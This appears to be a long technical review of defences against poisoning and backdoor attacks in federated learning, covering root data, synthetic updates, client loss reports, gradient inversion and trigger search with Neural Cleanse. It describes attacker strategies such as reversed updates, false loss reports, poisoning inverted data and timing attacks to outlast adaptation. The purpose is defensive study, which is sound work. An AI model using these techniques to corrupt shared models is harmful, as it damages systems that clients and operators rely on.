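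$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J\big(\theta + \eta\,\hat{\nabla} J(\tau),\; \phi^*_{\xi}\big)\Big],$$

where $\xi$ is the type of attack, $\phi^*_{\xi}$ is that attacker's best response, $J$ is the server's expected total reward and $\tau$ is a record of some rounds of play. The term $\eta\,\hat{\nabla} J(\tau)$ is the adaptation. It makes choices that led to high rewards more likely, so the server has to know the reward in real rounds as well as simulated ones.

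Training in simulation was not enough. When Li and colleagues left out the adaptation, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under reversed updates was 13%, barely better than guessing. But the real reward depends on the clients' data $D_1, \dots, D_n$, which the server can't see. Li and colleagues replace this data partly with inverted data, as the next section describes. Other substitutes don't require the server to reconstruct clients' examples.

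### Root data

A server with a few examples of its own can measure any model's loss directly. These examples might come from a public dataset or from volunteers. Li and colleagues mention that Google and Mozilla have testers who accept weaker privacy than ordinary users.

In FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues published in 2021, the server trains on its root data in each round to get a reference update. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales every update to the reference's length and averages them, weighted by trust score. If the reference is (1, 0), a client that sends (1.6, 1.2) has a score of 0.8, and its update shrinks to (0.8, 0.6). A client that sends (−30, 0) has a score of zero, so its update has no influence.

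*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) ranks the clients' models by their loss on the server's root data. The server starts with the best model, averages in the second best, then the third, and stops when the loss no longer falls. Suppose three models have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0. If the average of the first two has a loss of 0.4, the server keeps that average. If adding the third raises the loss to 0.9, the server leaves that model out.

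This can work even when most clients are malicious. With eight of ten clients training on wrong labels, FedGreed kept 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every other rule in the comparison fell below 10%. The server had about 5,000 root images, far more than the 200 or fewer that Li and colleagues assumed. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that sorts clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and uses only the first. It needs only the server and one client to be honest, but it may discard honest clients when nobody is attacking, because it always splits clients into two groups.

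Both methods depend on honest models doing well on the root data, which may not happen if clients hold very different data. Suppose an honest client has pictures from only two of ten classes. Its model might predict those two perfectly and give the correct class a probability of 0.001 on the other eight. On balanced root data its average loss would be about 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5. A useless model that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of only 2.3, so the server would rank it above the honest one. In FedGreed's tests with very uneven data, three noisy clients out of ten reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Multi-Krum, which uses no root data, reached 24%.

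Root data can also be too scarce or biased. Li and colleagues varied it in a test on handwritten digits under reversed updates.

| Root data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 examples, balanced | 89.5% |
| 60 examples, balanced | 85.5% |
| 20 examples, balanced | 69.0% |
| 40% of examples from one class | 86.1% |
| 70% of examples from one class | 75.7% |

Twenty examples drawn at random from ten equally likely classes miss 1.2 classes on average. In this test the sample missed two, so the server could not detect damage to those classes. Small samples also make the score noisy. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of three points on 100 examples and almost seven on 20. Comparing two models on the same examples cancels some of this noise, but small differences between settings would still be hard to see.

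Fang and colleagues argue that root data is often impractical because a server can't easily know what the clients' data look like, and that holding it could itself infringe privacy. The privacy objection is weaker for public or volunteered data, but such data is also less likely to resemble the clients' data as a whole.

### Data that the server generates

A server with only a small sample of data can train a generative model on it to produce more. Li and colleagues made many rotated and recoloured copies of 200 examples, then trained a GAN for digits and a diffusion model for CIFAR-10. The server used the generated images to simulate a federation of ten clients, including attackers, before real training began.

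The images were poor training material. A CIFAR-10 model trained only on them averaged 38% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary federated training and 26% for a model trained on the original examples alone. This matters less because the server uses the images only to choose between defences. A sample too small to train an accurate model may still be enough to show that one setting damages the model more than another.

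However, if a generator's seed examples contain no pictures of a class, the data it generates will probably contain none either. The server also needs a way to get the seed examples, and in Li and colleagues' appendix it uses gradient inversion.

### Synthetic updates

Fang and colleagues avoid data altogether. In their method, FoundationFL, the server adds synthetic updates to the ones it receives, which are simply copies of one client's update. It works as follows:

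1. For each weight, find the largest and smallest values that any client sent. These form two extreme updates.
2. Measure how far each client's update is from the nearer of the two extremes.
3. Copy the update that is farthest away, usually half as many times as there are clients.
4. Apply the trimmed mean or the median to the real and copied updates together.

Suppose five clients propose changes of 0, 0, 3, 5 and 10 to a weight, and the two zeros come from attackers trying to stall training. The median is 3. The extremes are 0 and 10, and the value farthest from both is 5. If the server adds two more copies of 5, the median becomes 5, which is also the median of the three honest values.

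In the digit test, FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had an error of 5% under all seven attacks in the main comparison, the same as without an attack. There are two reasons for caution. If the server selects a malicious update, that update counts 51 times among 150, although the trimmed mean or median still removes its most extreme values. Fang and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes that the server makes its synthetic updates from clean data, which the method does not do.

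FoundationFL also doesn't provide a reward, because the server never measures a loss. The server therefore can't determine whether trimming 10% of the values would have worked better than trimming 20%. This means the server can't use synthetic updates to train a learned defence, though they can replace one in some cases.

### Asking clients for their losses

Each client could measure the model's average loss on its own data and report that one number. The server could then average the reports to get $F$, which it cannot measure itself. A single number reveals far less than a gradient with millions of values, and the client can protect it with a little noise.

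Suppose a client has 1,000 examples and clips each loss to the range from 0 to 5, so that a loss of 8 counts as 5. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 5/1,000 = 0.005. The client adds noise to the average from a Laplace distribution, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, and reports the result. Shifting the average by 0.005 changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most $e^{0.005/b}$. With $b = 0.005$ this bound is $e$, which gives differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.007, and averaging 100 such reports reduces it to 0.0007.

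This guarantee covers one report and one example, and the privacy budgets of repeated reports add up. If 10% of clients take part in each round, a client would report about ten times in 100 rounds, and keeping its total at $\varepsilon = 1$ would require ten times as much noise. The average of the ten clients' reports in a round would then have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is still quite accurate.

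Hiding a client's whole dataset would require 1,000 times as much noise on each report as in the first example, because replacing all of the data could change the client's average by 5. Clients could instead use secure aggregation and add the noise jointly. Replacing one client among 100 changes the overall average by at most 0.05, so noise with a scale of 0.05 on that average would be enough.

The reward depends on the model after the post-training defence, so the server would have to send that version out as well. This adds a download in each round and lets the attackers study the defence before training ends.

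### When clients lie

The bigger problem is that malicious clients can report any number. If ten of 100 equally weighted clients lie, and each moves its report by up to 5, the average moves by up to 0.5. This is about 700 times the privacy noise in the first example.

Attackers can also report false losses to mislead the learning program. They receive the shared model, so they can check whether their attack is working. They could report the lowest possible loss when the attack is working and the highest when it isn't.

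| | Weak defence setting | Strong defence setting |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of 90 honest clients | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reports from 10 lying clients | 0 | 5 |
| Average of all reports | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The strong setting is better, but the server would rate it worse and learn to weaken its own defence. With these numbers of clients, the attackers can reverse any comparison in which the honest averages differ by less than about 0.56.

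Taking the median of the reports is an obvious remedy. Ten falsely low reports among 100 shift the median only to about the 45th percentile of the honest reports, and ten falsely high ones to about the 56th. In the example above, the median would rank the settings correctly if the honest losses are close together. But the median does not reflect how badly the model does for clients with unusual data, whose high losses may be honest.

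*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) suggests removing outlying reports with a test based on the median absolute deviation. For reports of 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.7. The distances from it are 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with a median of 0.1. The report of 0 is seven times that far from the median, so the server would reject it. A smaller lie, such as 0.5, would probably pass.

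A server can also compare a client's reports with its earlier ones. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, flag a client if its reported loss jumps between rounds or hardly changes while still high. A flagged client has less influence for several rounds, then regains it if its reports look normal. In a test with five clients and one liar, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84% with this method and 41% with plain averaging.

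The size of that gap is puzzling because plain averaging does not use reported losses, so false reports alone could not have reduced its accuracy to 41%. The malicious client must have done something else, or the baseline must have differed from ordinary FedAvg. A client might also avoid detection by changing its false reports gradually. If the server tolerates changes of 10% per round, a client can reduce its reported loss to 12% of the starting value in 20 rounds. Bhaskar and colleagues leave groups of cooperating attackers to future work.

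Parsa and colleagues' own method, FedLAW, checks the reports against the gradients. The server makes a provisional update, sends the resulting model to the clients, and asks for their losses and gradients on it. Client $i$ then gets the score

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\Big\langle g_i,\; \sum_j w_j\,\tilde{g}_j \Big\rangle - \beta \tilde{f}_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the client's current weight in the average, $g_i$ is its earlier gradient, $\tilde{g}_j$ and $\tilde{f}_j$ are client $j$'s gradient and reported loss on the provisional model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A low reported loss raises the score, but a gradient that points away from the group's direction lowers it. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores and caps the weight of each.

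Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the inner product is 1 for an honest client and −1 for one that reverses its gradient. The attacker loses 0.2$\beta$ relative to the honest client, so it must under-report its loss by more than 0.2 to keep up. It may succeed for a round or so. In Parsa and colleagues' experiment, under-reporting delayed but did not prevent the exclusion of malicious clients. A version of the method that used only losses was slower to exclude clients who sent reversed gradients with honest-looking losses.

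When 40% of 200 clients flipped labels on CIFAR-10, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for the next best defence. It assumes that most clients are honest and that the server has a good estimate of how many to exclude. Parsa and colleagues designed it for cross-silo training, where the same organisations return in every round.

All these checks need each client's report, and FedLAW also needs each client's gradient. Secure aggregation would hide both, so a server can't easily use it to protect the reports and still inspect them for lies.

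### Why clean data misses a backdoor

The average loss on clean data can fail to reveal an attack, even if every client reports its loss honestly. For example, a neuron might have weights (0.5, 1, 0), where the third input is a corner pixel that is black, with a value of 0, in every ordinary picture. If an attacker changes the third weight from 0 to 100, the neuron's output on every ordinary picture stays the same, and so does the loss, however many clean examples the server or the clients use. Training on clean data does not correct the weight either, because an input of 0 gives it a gradient of 0. But a white corner pixel, with a value of 1, now adds 100 to the neuron's output.

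Triggers in real networks are less tidy, but the effect is similar. Li and colleagues tested plain averaging and found that the model's average accuracy was 70.8% without an attack and 71.4% with a backdoor that worked on every triggered image. On phone sensor data, Fang and colleagues found that plain averaging gave an error of 5% with or without a backdoor attack, which succeeded 91% of the time. A reward based on clean data would not penalise either backdoor.

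If the server knew the trigger, it could add the trigger to some of its images and include the model's mistakes on them in the reward. But it doesn't, and there are too many possible triggers to test one by one. A 3×3 patch of black and white pixels can have 512 patterns and 900 positions in a 32×32 image, which makes about 4.6 million combinations with ten possible target labels. Real triggers may also be larger and use colours. Only the attackers know the trigger, so asking clients for reports doesn't help.

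Li and colleagues trained a generative model to produce triggers that do as much damage as possible, then trained the server's defence against them. This helped only partly. When the server didn't know the real trigger, the backdoor still worked on nearly 50% of triggered images at the end of training. When it knew the trigger but not the target label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded against the wrong label.

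## How does a server estimate rewards by inverting gradients?

In the learned defence of Li and colleagues, the server has to find out during real training whether its latest settings helped. The reward depends on client data, which the server never sees, so it reconstructs images from the updates it receives, using Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, and measures the model's loss on those. The images must be labelled and resemble the clients' data closely enough for better settings to get higher scores, but they don't have to reproduce any particular client's photograph.

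The server trains a policy, a neural network that chooses the settings for each round. It trains the policy first in simulation, then adapts it to the real attack during the early rounds of real training. The server needs estimated rewards for this second stage.

### The recipe began as an attack

In the paper that introduced most of this method, the attackers did the inverting. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, considered a group of malicious clients that want to do as much damage as possible over a whole training run. To plan ahead, the group has to predict how the server and the honest clients will respond, and for this it needs data like theirs. The attack has three phases:

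1. For the first 100 rounds, the malicious clients hold back. They subtract successive shared models to estimate the combined gradient, then invert it to get 32 images per round.
2. They build a simulator from the inverted images and their own data. In it they train an attack policy by reinforcement learning, with the rise in the model's loss as the reward.
3. From round 100 they attack, always with the latest version of the policy, which keeps learning until round 400.

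The inverted images were noisy, so the attackers cleaned them with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover original pictures from artificially noised copies. They trained it on their own real images.

With 20 malicious clients among 100, the attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10% when the server used Krum, and to about 50% when it clipped updates and took the median. The attack needed at least eight malicious clients to do serious damage.

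Li, Sun and Zheng also measured how much inversion contributed. Accuracy stayed below 10% when the attackers planned with both inverted images and 200 real ones, but slowly rose back to 20% when they planned with the real images alone. In a third version, the attackers had no labelled data and used their 200 real images only to train the denoiser, so they planned entirely with inverted images. They still did more damage than the older attacks. Inverted images were therefore good enough to plan with, but a small amount of real data was almost as good.

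Inversion was also slow, taking about 100 seconds to reconstruct 32 images of digits on the group's hardware. The group skipped it for CIFAR-10 because it would have taken too long.

The paper ends by suggesting that a server could respond by adjusting its own rules during training. Henger Li and Zizhan Zheng, who co-wrote it, went on to build such a defence with colleagues. They presented an early version in a workshop paper, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023). A technical report with the same title (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that practises on images from generative models and then adapts to feedback in real rounds. The October 2024 paper explains how the server estimates that feedback.

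### Practising against simulated attackers

In the server's simulated federation, the malicious clients use the learned attack from 2022 and a similar one for backdoors. Li and colleagues reason that a defence that withstands these strong attacks should also withstand weaker ones. The server repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. Draw ten attacks at random from a list.
2. For each attack, make a copy of the current policy and play a run of training rounds, 200 for digits or 500 for CIFAR-10.
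3. Let the attacker learn to exploit the copy, and let the copy learn to resist the attacker, for ten learning steps each.
4. Replace the policy with the average of the ten adapted copies.

Suppose the policy were one number, the share of values to trim, and the server drew only three attacks. If the copies ended at 10%, 20% and 30%, the new policy would be 20%. This may not be the best setting for any of the three attacks, but it is close to the best setting for each, so the server can adapt quickly to a real attack.

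The simulated attackers need to learn too. Li and colleagues compared this policy with one trained only against fixed attacks. When the real attacker could learn, the policy trained against fixed attacks adapted slowly on digits and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, while the first policy adapted quickly on both.

### Where the first 200 examples come from

The paper gives two accounts of where the simulated clients' training data comes from. In the main text, Li and colleagues assume that the server holds root data drawn at random from all the clients' data, with 100 examples for digits and 200 for CIFAR-10. In an appendix, they write that the server holds 200 examples, balanced across the classes, which it obtained by inverting gradients in the first 20 rounds of federated training.

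The difference matters because the first account requires clients to share some of their examples, whereas the second requires only their updates. The second also has a timing problem, because the server is supposed to run its simulations before real training begins but needs data from the first 20 real rounds. It could pause after round 20, but it would then have to simulate at least 200,000 rounds (100 repetitions with ten attacks and 200 rounds each). It could also use updates from an earlier training run with the same clients. The first rounds do suit inversion, though, because gradient matching works best on a model that has barely trained.

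Whichever source the examples come from, the server expands them with the generative models described in the previous section, to imitate a training set of 60,000 images. It trains these models on altered copies of the examples, 5,000 for digits and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. This expansion doesn't fill gaps in the examples, but the server may fill them later by inverting more updates.

### One round of online estimation

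Real training has 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. The server adapts its policy during the first 50 rounds for digits and the first 100 for CIFAR-10. In each of these rounds, it does the following:

1. It runs gradient matching on 32 random images with random labels, using up to 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, with a step size of 0.05 and a total variation weight of 0.02.
2. It cleans the images with a denoising autoencoder, trained on pictures with added noise of standard deviation 0.3.
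3. It distorts the images with noise and other alterations, which Li and colleagues intend as protection for the clients' privacy (a later section examines whether it works), and mixes them with the generated images.
4. It searches the shared model for a hidden trigger.
5. It measures the loss of the model, after the post-training defence, on the mixed data and on images with the trigger, and uses the negative as the reward.
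6. It uses the rewards to update the policy.

The policy takes 100 learning steps in total, using runs of 100 rounds for digits and 200 for CIFAR-10. That is twice the number of real rounds available for adaptation, so the server must simulate at least part of what it learns from. It probably does this while waiting for clients, which can take up to ten minutes per round according to Li and colleagues.

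Each inverted image probably blends features of several real images instead of copying one. Each client computes one gradient on a batch of 128 images, so the server looks for 32 images whose gradient matches that of 128. The server may instead invert the combined update, in which case the 32 images have to match the gradient of 1,280. This is plausible because the appendix describes what happens "if no attacker is selected in the current epoch", a case that mattered to the attackers in 2022 but does not arise for a server, which receives updates in every round. Earlier sections found that gradient matching mostly fails to separate the images in batches this large, especially on a ResNet-18, the network used here for CIFAR-10.

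The denoiser is another weak point. The attackers in 2022 trained theirs on their own clean pictures. A server without clean pictures would have to train its denoiser on earlier reconstructions, so the denoiser would also learn to reproduce their flaws. The method therefore seems to work best for a server that already has some root data.

### Finding the trigger

As the previous section explained, a model's loss on clean images can't reveal a backdoor. The server therefore looks for the trigger with Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest change that makes a model give a chosen label to every image. For each class $c$, it solves

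$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(w,\; (1-m)\,x + m\,p,\; c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

where $w$ is the model, $p$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels of the image $x$ the pattern replaces. The first term is low if the patched images get the label $c$, and the second keeps the patch small. In an ordinary model, turning every picture into a truck takes a large patch. If the model has a backdoor for trucks, a small one is enough. For the backdoor in the previous section that reacts to a single corner pixel, the search should find that pixel.

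The search needs the model and some clean images, and Li and colleagues give it both generated and inverted ones. The server can then add the recovered patch to images, keep their correct labels and include the loss on them in the reward. The paper has no formula for the combined reward, but it mentions a weight of 0.5 for backdoors. With equal weights, the estimate would be

$$\tilde{r} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{F}_{\text{clean}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{F}_{\text{trigger}},$$

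where the two losses are averages over the server's clean and patched images. Suppose one defence setting leaves a clean loss of 0.3 and a loss of 4.1 on patched images, and a stricter one leaves 0.5 and 0.7. On clean images alone, the first setting looks better. The combined reward is −2.2 for the first and −0.6 for the second, so the server learns to prefer the stricter one.

### When a rough sample is enough

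The server only compares settings, so an error matters only if it differs between settings, which can happen when a class is missing.

Suppose the clients' data contain ten equally common classes. Under setting A, the model has a loss of 0.5 on nine classes and 3.0 on the tenth, perhaps because the server trimmed away the updates of the few clients who hold that class. Under setting B, the loss is 0.6 on every class. The true average loss is 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, so B is better. But if the server's images don't include the tenth class, the server measures 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, and learns to choose A.

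Now suppose the server inverts some updates and obtains blurred images of the tenth class, which make up a tenth of its data. Blurring makes the images harder to classify, so B's loss on them might be 1.1 instead of 0.6. A's loss might be 2.8, since A does badly on the class anyway.

| Images the server uses | Loss under A | Loss under B | Server chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True client data | 0.75 | 0.60 | B |
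| No images of the tenth class | 0.50 | 0.60 | A |
| Blurred images of the tenth class | 0.73 | 0.65 | B |
| Unrecognisable images of the tenth class | 0.68 | 0.77 | A |

With blurred images, both measured losses are slightly wrong, but the server chooses the right setting. In the last row, the images are so poor that both models give every class a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of 2.3, and the server again chooses the wrong setting. Blurring therefore helps only while the images still show what class they belong to.

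The server doesn't need many such images. If they were sharp, B would score higher once they made up more than 4% of the data. With the blurred ones, the threshold is about 6%. Inversion is also a reasonable way to find a missing class, because labels are easier to recover from a gradient than images are.

Li, Sun and Zheng proved a related result for attackers. Suppose the data distribution of every honest client is within a distance $\delta$ of the attackers' estimate, where the distance is roughly how much one would have to change the examples in one to turn it into the other. Then planning with the estimate instead of the true data costs the attackers at most

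$$2H\epsilon\delta\,\big[(L + L_v)\,L_z\,\eta + 2L\big]$$

in total reward. Here $H$ is the number of rounds, $\epsilon$ is the share of honest clients and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constants $L$, $L_z$ and $L_v$ limit how quickly the loss, its gradient and the attackers' best achievable reward can change.

The bound shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, so somewhat inaccurate data should make the policy only somewhat worse. But $\delta$ can't reach zero if honest clients hold different kinds of data, however well the attackers estimate the mixture. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a single example per client in each round. Li and colleagues don't prove a matching result for a server, although much of the reasoning should carry over.

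### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested three versions of the defence on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor attacker that also learns. The versions differ in what the server has available.

| Version | What the server uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | True client data, the real trigger and the target label | Removes the backdoor and keeps accuracy high |
| Black-box, trigger unknown | Generated images and generated triggers | Backdoor still works on nearly 50% of triggered images |
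| Black-box, label unknown | Generated images and the real trigger | Unstable, sometimes guards the wrong label |
| Grey-box | As black-box, plus inversion and trigger recovery in real rounds | More stable when the label is unknown, "nearly a 70% mitigation" when the trigger is |

The white-box version is an upper limit that no real server could reach. The grey-box version is the proposed method, and it did better than the black-box one in both tests.

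The size of the improvement is less clear. If a 70% mitigation means that the backdoor fails on 70% of triggered images, it still works on about 30%, which is 20 points lower than without inversion and trigger recovery. If it means a 70% reduction from the black-box result, the backdoor works on about 15%. Either rate would be a serious problem in a model that people rely on. The tests were also easier than real training, because the server already knew either the trigger or the target label in each one, and a real server would know neither.

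Other results support the two-stage design. The table gives average accuracy over the first 250 rounds for digits and the first 500 for CIFAR-10. In every row except the first, malicious clients sent reversed updates.

| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90% | 71% |
| Simulation only | 61% | 13% |
| Online adaptation only | 41% | 38% |
| Both | 90% | 69% |

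On CIFAR-10, a policy straight from the simulation did no better than plain averaging under the same attack. The simulated federation evidently differed too much from the real one. Online adaptation from a random starting policy did better on CIFAR-10 but worse on digits, and neither stage came close to the two together. (The CIFAR-10 figure for both stages comes from the version that practised against fixed attacks, including this one.)

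The defence also did well against backdoors on digits, limiting their success rates to 1% for an ordinary backdoor, 23% for one split among clients and 21% for one from a learning attacker. Under Krum, the rates were 83%, 44% and 99%. CRFL, a defence that clips the model and adds noise to it, was slightly better against the split backdoor, at 22%, but much worse against the other two.

### What the experiments left mixed together

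The grey-box version adds both inverted images and recovered triggers. Li and colleagues did not test either alone, so the improvement can't be credited to inversion. Trigger recovery may explain most of the improvement, because the black-box version had failed when the server didn't know the trigger or the target label, and Neural Cleanse looks for both. Neural Cleanse could have searched for them with generated images instead of inverted ones.

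Four runs under the same attack, one with neither addition, two with one addition each and one with both, would separate the effects. Repeating each run with different random seeds would also help, since Li and colleagues fixed the seeds in their experiments and did not report the spread between runs.

The effect of inversion on the ordinary reward is also unknown. Inversion's most direct use is to estimate the loss on clean client data, and the natural test would be untargeted attacks, which try to ruin the model's overall accuracy. But the only comparison with and without inversion used backdoor attacks. Comparing simulation alone with the full method shows that feedback from real rounds matters, but not that it has to come from inverted images, since the server could have measured the loss on generated ones.

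The tests with scarce or biased root data from the previous section provide indirect evidence. In the most biased sample, one class was missing. Li and colleagues write that the server could eventually learn the missing data through inversion, but adapted more slowly. This matches the example above, and the explanation is plausible. However, they report no run without inversion for comparison, and accuracy still fell by 20 points when the server had 20 examples instead of 100, which suggests that inversion was at best a slow remedy.

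The 2022 test is still the closest thing to a clean one. There, too, the policy worked without inverted images, and adding them made an already strong attack somewhat stronger.

The 2024 paper is still a preprint, and it appears to have no journal or conference version and no independent replication. Repeating the work would be difficult because the paper is inconsistent about some settings as well as about the origin of the first 200 examples. For instance, the default number of malicious clients in untargeted attacks is 10 in the main text but 20 in the appendix. The paper also gives no running time for inverting CIFAR-10 images, which the same group had found impractical two years earlier.

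### Could poisoners corrupt the inverted data?

A server that learns from reconstructed data has to trust the client updates it inverts, some of which come from attackers. In Li, Sun and Zheng's work, malicious clients waited 100 rounds before attacking because attacking earlier could "blur the gradient information" and make the inverted data less accurate. Poisoners who don't wait would also make the server's reconstructed data less accurate, even unintentionally.

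A malicious client can also mislead the server on purpose by inventing examples, labelling them as it likes and sending the gradient that an honest client would compute on them. When the server inverts this gradient, it recovers the invented examples. In the two settings above, suppose the model under A has a high loss on the tenth class because it mistakes those pictures for the ninth class. A malicious client that wants the server to choose A can send gradients of tenth-class pictures labelled as the ninth. The loss on these might be 0.2 under A and 4.0 under B.

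If such pictures make up a tenth of the server's data and the rest is accurate, the measured loss is about 0.70 for A and 0.94 for B, so the server chooses A. A share of 4% would be enough to produce the same choice. With ten malicious clients among 100, attackers send about a tenth of the updates in an average round, so they could supply about 5% of the server's data even if generated images made up half of it.

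An ordinary backdoor attack might have a similar effect by accident. The attacker trains on pictures that carry the trigger and the wrong label, so inversion may return some of these pictures to the server. If the server treats them as clean data, it gives a higher reward to models that respond to the trigger. Inspecting the images might reveal the trigger, but the pipeline does not include this check. Li and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who targets the inverted data.

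The first 200 examples are the most exposed. According to the appendix, the server reconstructs them before it has a trained policy, and everything it learns in simulation depends on them.

A server could invert each client's update separately and look for suspicious reconstructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, did this on digits under four kinds of attack. The images reconstructed from an honest client stayed similar from round to round, while those from malicious clients varied without a pattern. The defence they built on this observation, described in the next section, should work against attackers who distort their updates directly. But it might miss a client that computes its gradient honestly on the same invented pictures every round, because that client's reconstructions would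 probably look stable.

Attackers can also wait until the server stops adapting its policy, after the first 50 or 100 rounds. A group that behaves honestly until then would face a policy tuned to no attack. The 2022 attack starts at round 100 by design, but when Li and colleagues tested the defence, they prepared the learning attackers before training began, so the attackers had no reason to wait. *Learning to evade* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients learn when to send harmful updates and when to behave well. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 27% against a defence that scores each client's reputation, while two older attacks left accuracy at about 90% or higher. No one seems to have tried such an attack on a defence that learns from inverted data. A server could respond by adapting throughout training, but it would then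 have to invert updates in every round, including later ones, when the model has trained for longer and gradient matching works less well.

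## What else have servers done with inverted data?

Besides estimating rewards, servers can use gradient inversion to find malicious clients, choose between versions of a model, correct outdated client updates and produce extra training data. Inverted data used to find attackers only has to differ between honest and malicious clients, but data used to correct or train a model has to affect the model much as the clients' real data would.

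### Looking for the odd client out

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *FedInv*, use inversion to decide which clients to leave out. Each client returns its new weights and reports how many passes it made and its batch size. The server then does the following in every round:

1. It divides each client's weight change by the number of local steps and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the round, because changes shrink as the model converges.
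2. It starts from random inputs with random labels and adjusts the inputs, but not the labels, until their gradient matches the scaled change.
3. It subtracts the starting inputs. What remains is the client's dummy data.
4. It measures the distance between the dummy data of every pair of clients and uses the distances to give each client a score.
5. It splits the scores into two groups and averages only the updates of the larger group.

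Step 2 solves

$$\hat{x}_k = \arg\min_{x} \left\| \nabla_w L(x, y) - s^t\,\frac{w_k - w}{E\,n_k/B} \right\|^2,$$

where $w$ is the shared model, $w_k$ is the client's version after $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$, $y$ is the random labels, and $s^t$ is the scaling factor in round $t$.

The dummy data is more a fingerprint of the update than a reconstruction of the client's examples. In the digit experiments, the server treats the roughly 300 steps each client took per round as a single gradient, and the labels are made up. The formula as printed also matches the weight change, which points the opposite way from the gradient. None of this matters much for comparing clients, because the server treats them all alike.

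The server uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the values in one set must move to match another. For the lists (0, 2) and (1, 5), the values move by 1 and 3, so the distance is 2. The server computes this for each label and pixel and adds up the results.

The server scores each client by splitting that client's distances to the other clients into two groups and adding up the larger group. The paper's example has four clients, the last of which is malicious.

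| Client | Distances to the others | Larger group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.8 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.7, 2.8 | 5.5 |

Using the larger group makes it harder for attackers to improve each other's scores by sending similar updates. If eight of 20 clients send nearly the same harmful update, each of those updates is close to seven others, but its score comes from its distances to the 12 honest clients' updates.

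### How well FedInv worked

Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested FedInv with 20 clients, eight of them malicious, over 20 rounds. The data was very uneven, with 80% of the images of each digit or type of clothing going to two clients. In the Badnet attack, malicious clients add a trigger and a wrong label to 8% of their training images. In the other backdoor attack, they send one greatly enlarged update in the last round. The table gives the share of triggered images on which each backdoor worked.

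| Defence | Badnet, digits | Badnet, clothing | Enlarged update, digits | Enlarged update, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.94% | 85.53% | 91.14% | 78.31% |
| FLTrust | 87.17% | 55.34% | 1.67% | 3.13% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.84% | 1.34% | 47.25% | 0.94% |
| Loss-based rejection | 93.23% | 88.64% | 0.06% | 0.65% |
| FedInv | 0.07% | 0.92% | 0.04% | 0.62% |

FedInv was the only defence that stopped both backdoors on both datasets. Its clearest advantage was against Badnet on digits, where every other defence failed, probably because FedInv compares clients pixel by pixel. Ordinary digits are black in the corners, so if the trigger sits in a corner, only the attackers' updates would change the dummy data there. Multi-Krum compares whole updates, in which a few unusual weights can easily go unnoticed.

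But the tests don't show that inversion was necessary. FedInv also groups clients differently from the other defences, and the paper doesn't report a test of that grouping on the raw updates. If it worked equally well there, the server could skip the inversion.

Inversion added little against attacks that try to ruin overall accuracy. Loss-based rejection drops the updates that do worst on a clean dataset held by the server. Its accuracy was within 1.4 points of FedInv's in all 16 comparisons and slightly higher in ten, although the paper describes FedInv as consistently better. FedInv's advantage here is that it needs no clean data.

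The method requires the server to see each client's separate update, which secure aggregation would hide. The server must also run one inversion per client per round and compare every pair of clients. That is manageable for 20 clients, but a round with 5,000 phones would need 5,000 inversions and about 12.5 million comparisons.

A client could also cheat by making its update ten times larger and claiming ten times as many passes over its data. The server divides by the false number of steps when it inverts the update, so the dummy data looks normal, but it averages the enlarged update into the model. The server could prevent this by fixing the number of passes and checking the size of each update. Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested attackers who cooperate, with some sending obvious noise to draw attention away from the rest, and FedInv withstood them. They did not report an attacker who designs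 updates to produce ordinary dummy data.

### Judging a client without the others

Comparing clients with each other works badly if honest clients hold very different data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that an honest client's inverted data stays similar from round to round. In their defence, the server measures how closely a client's inverted data resembles both its own inverted data from earlier rounds and the data inverted from the shared model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning turns these similarities into the client's weight in the average.

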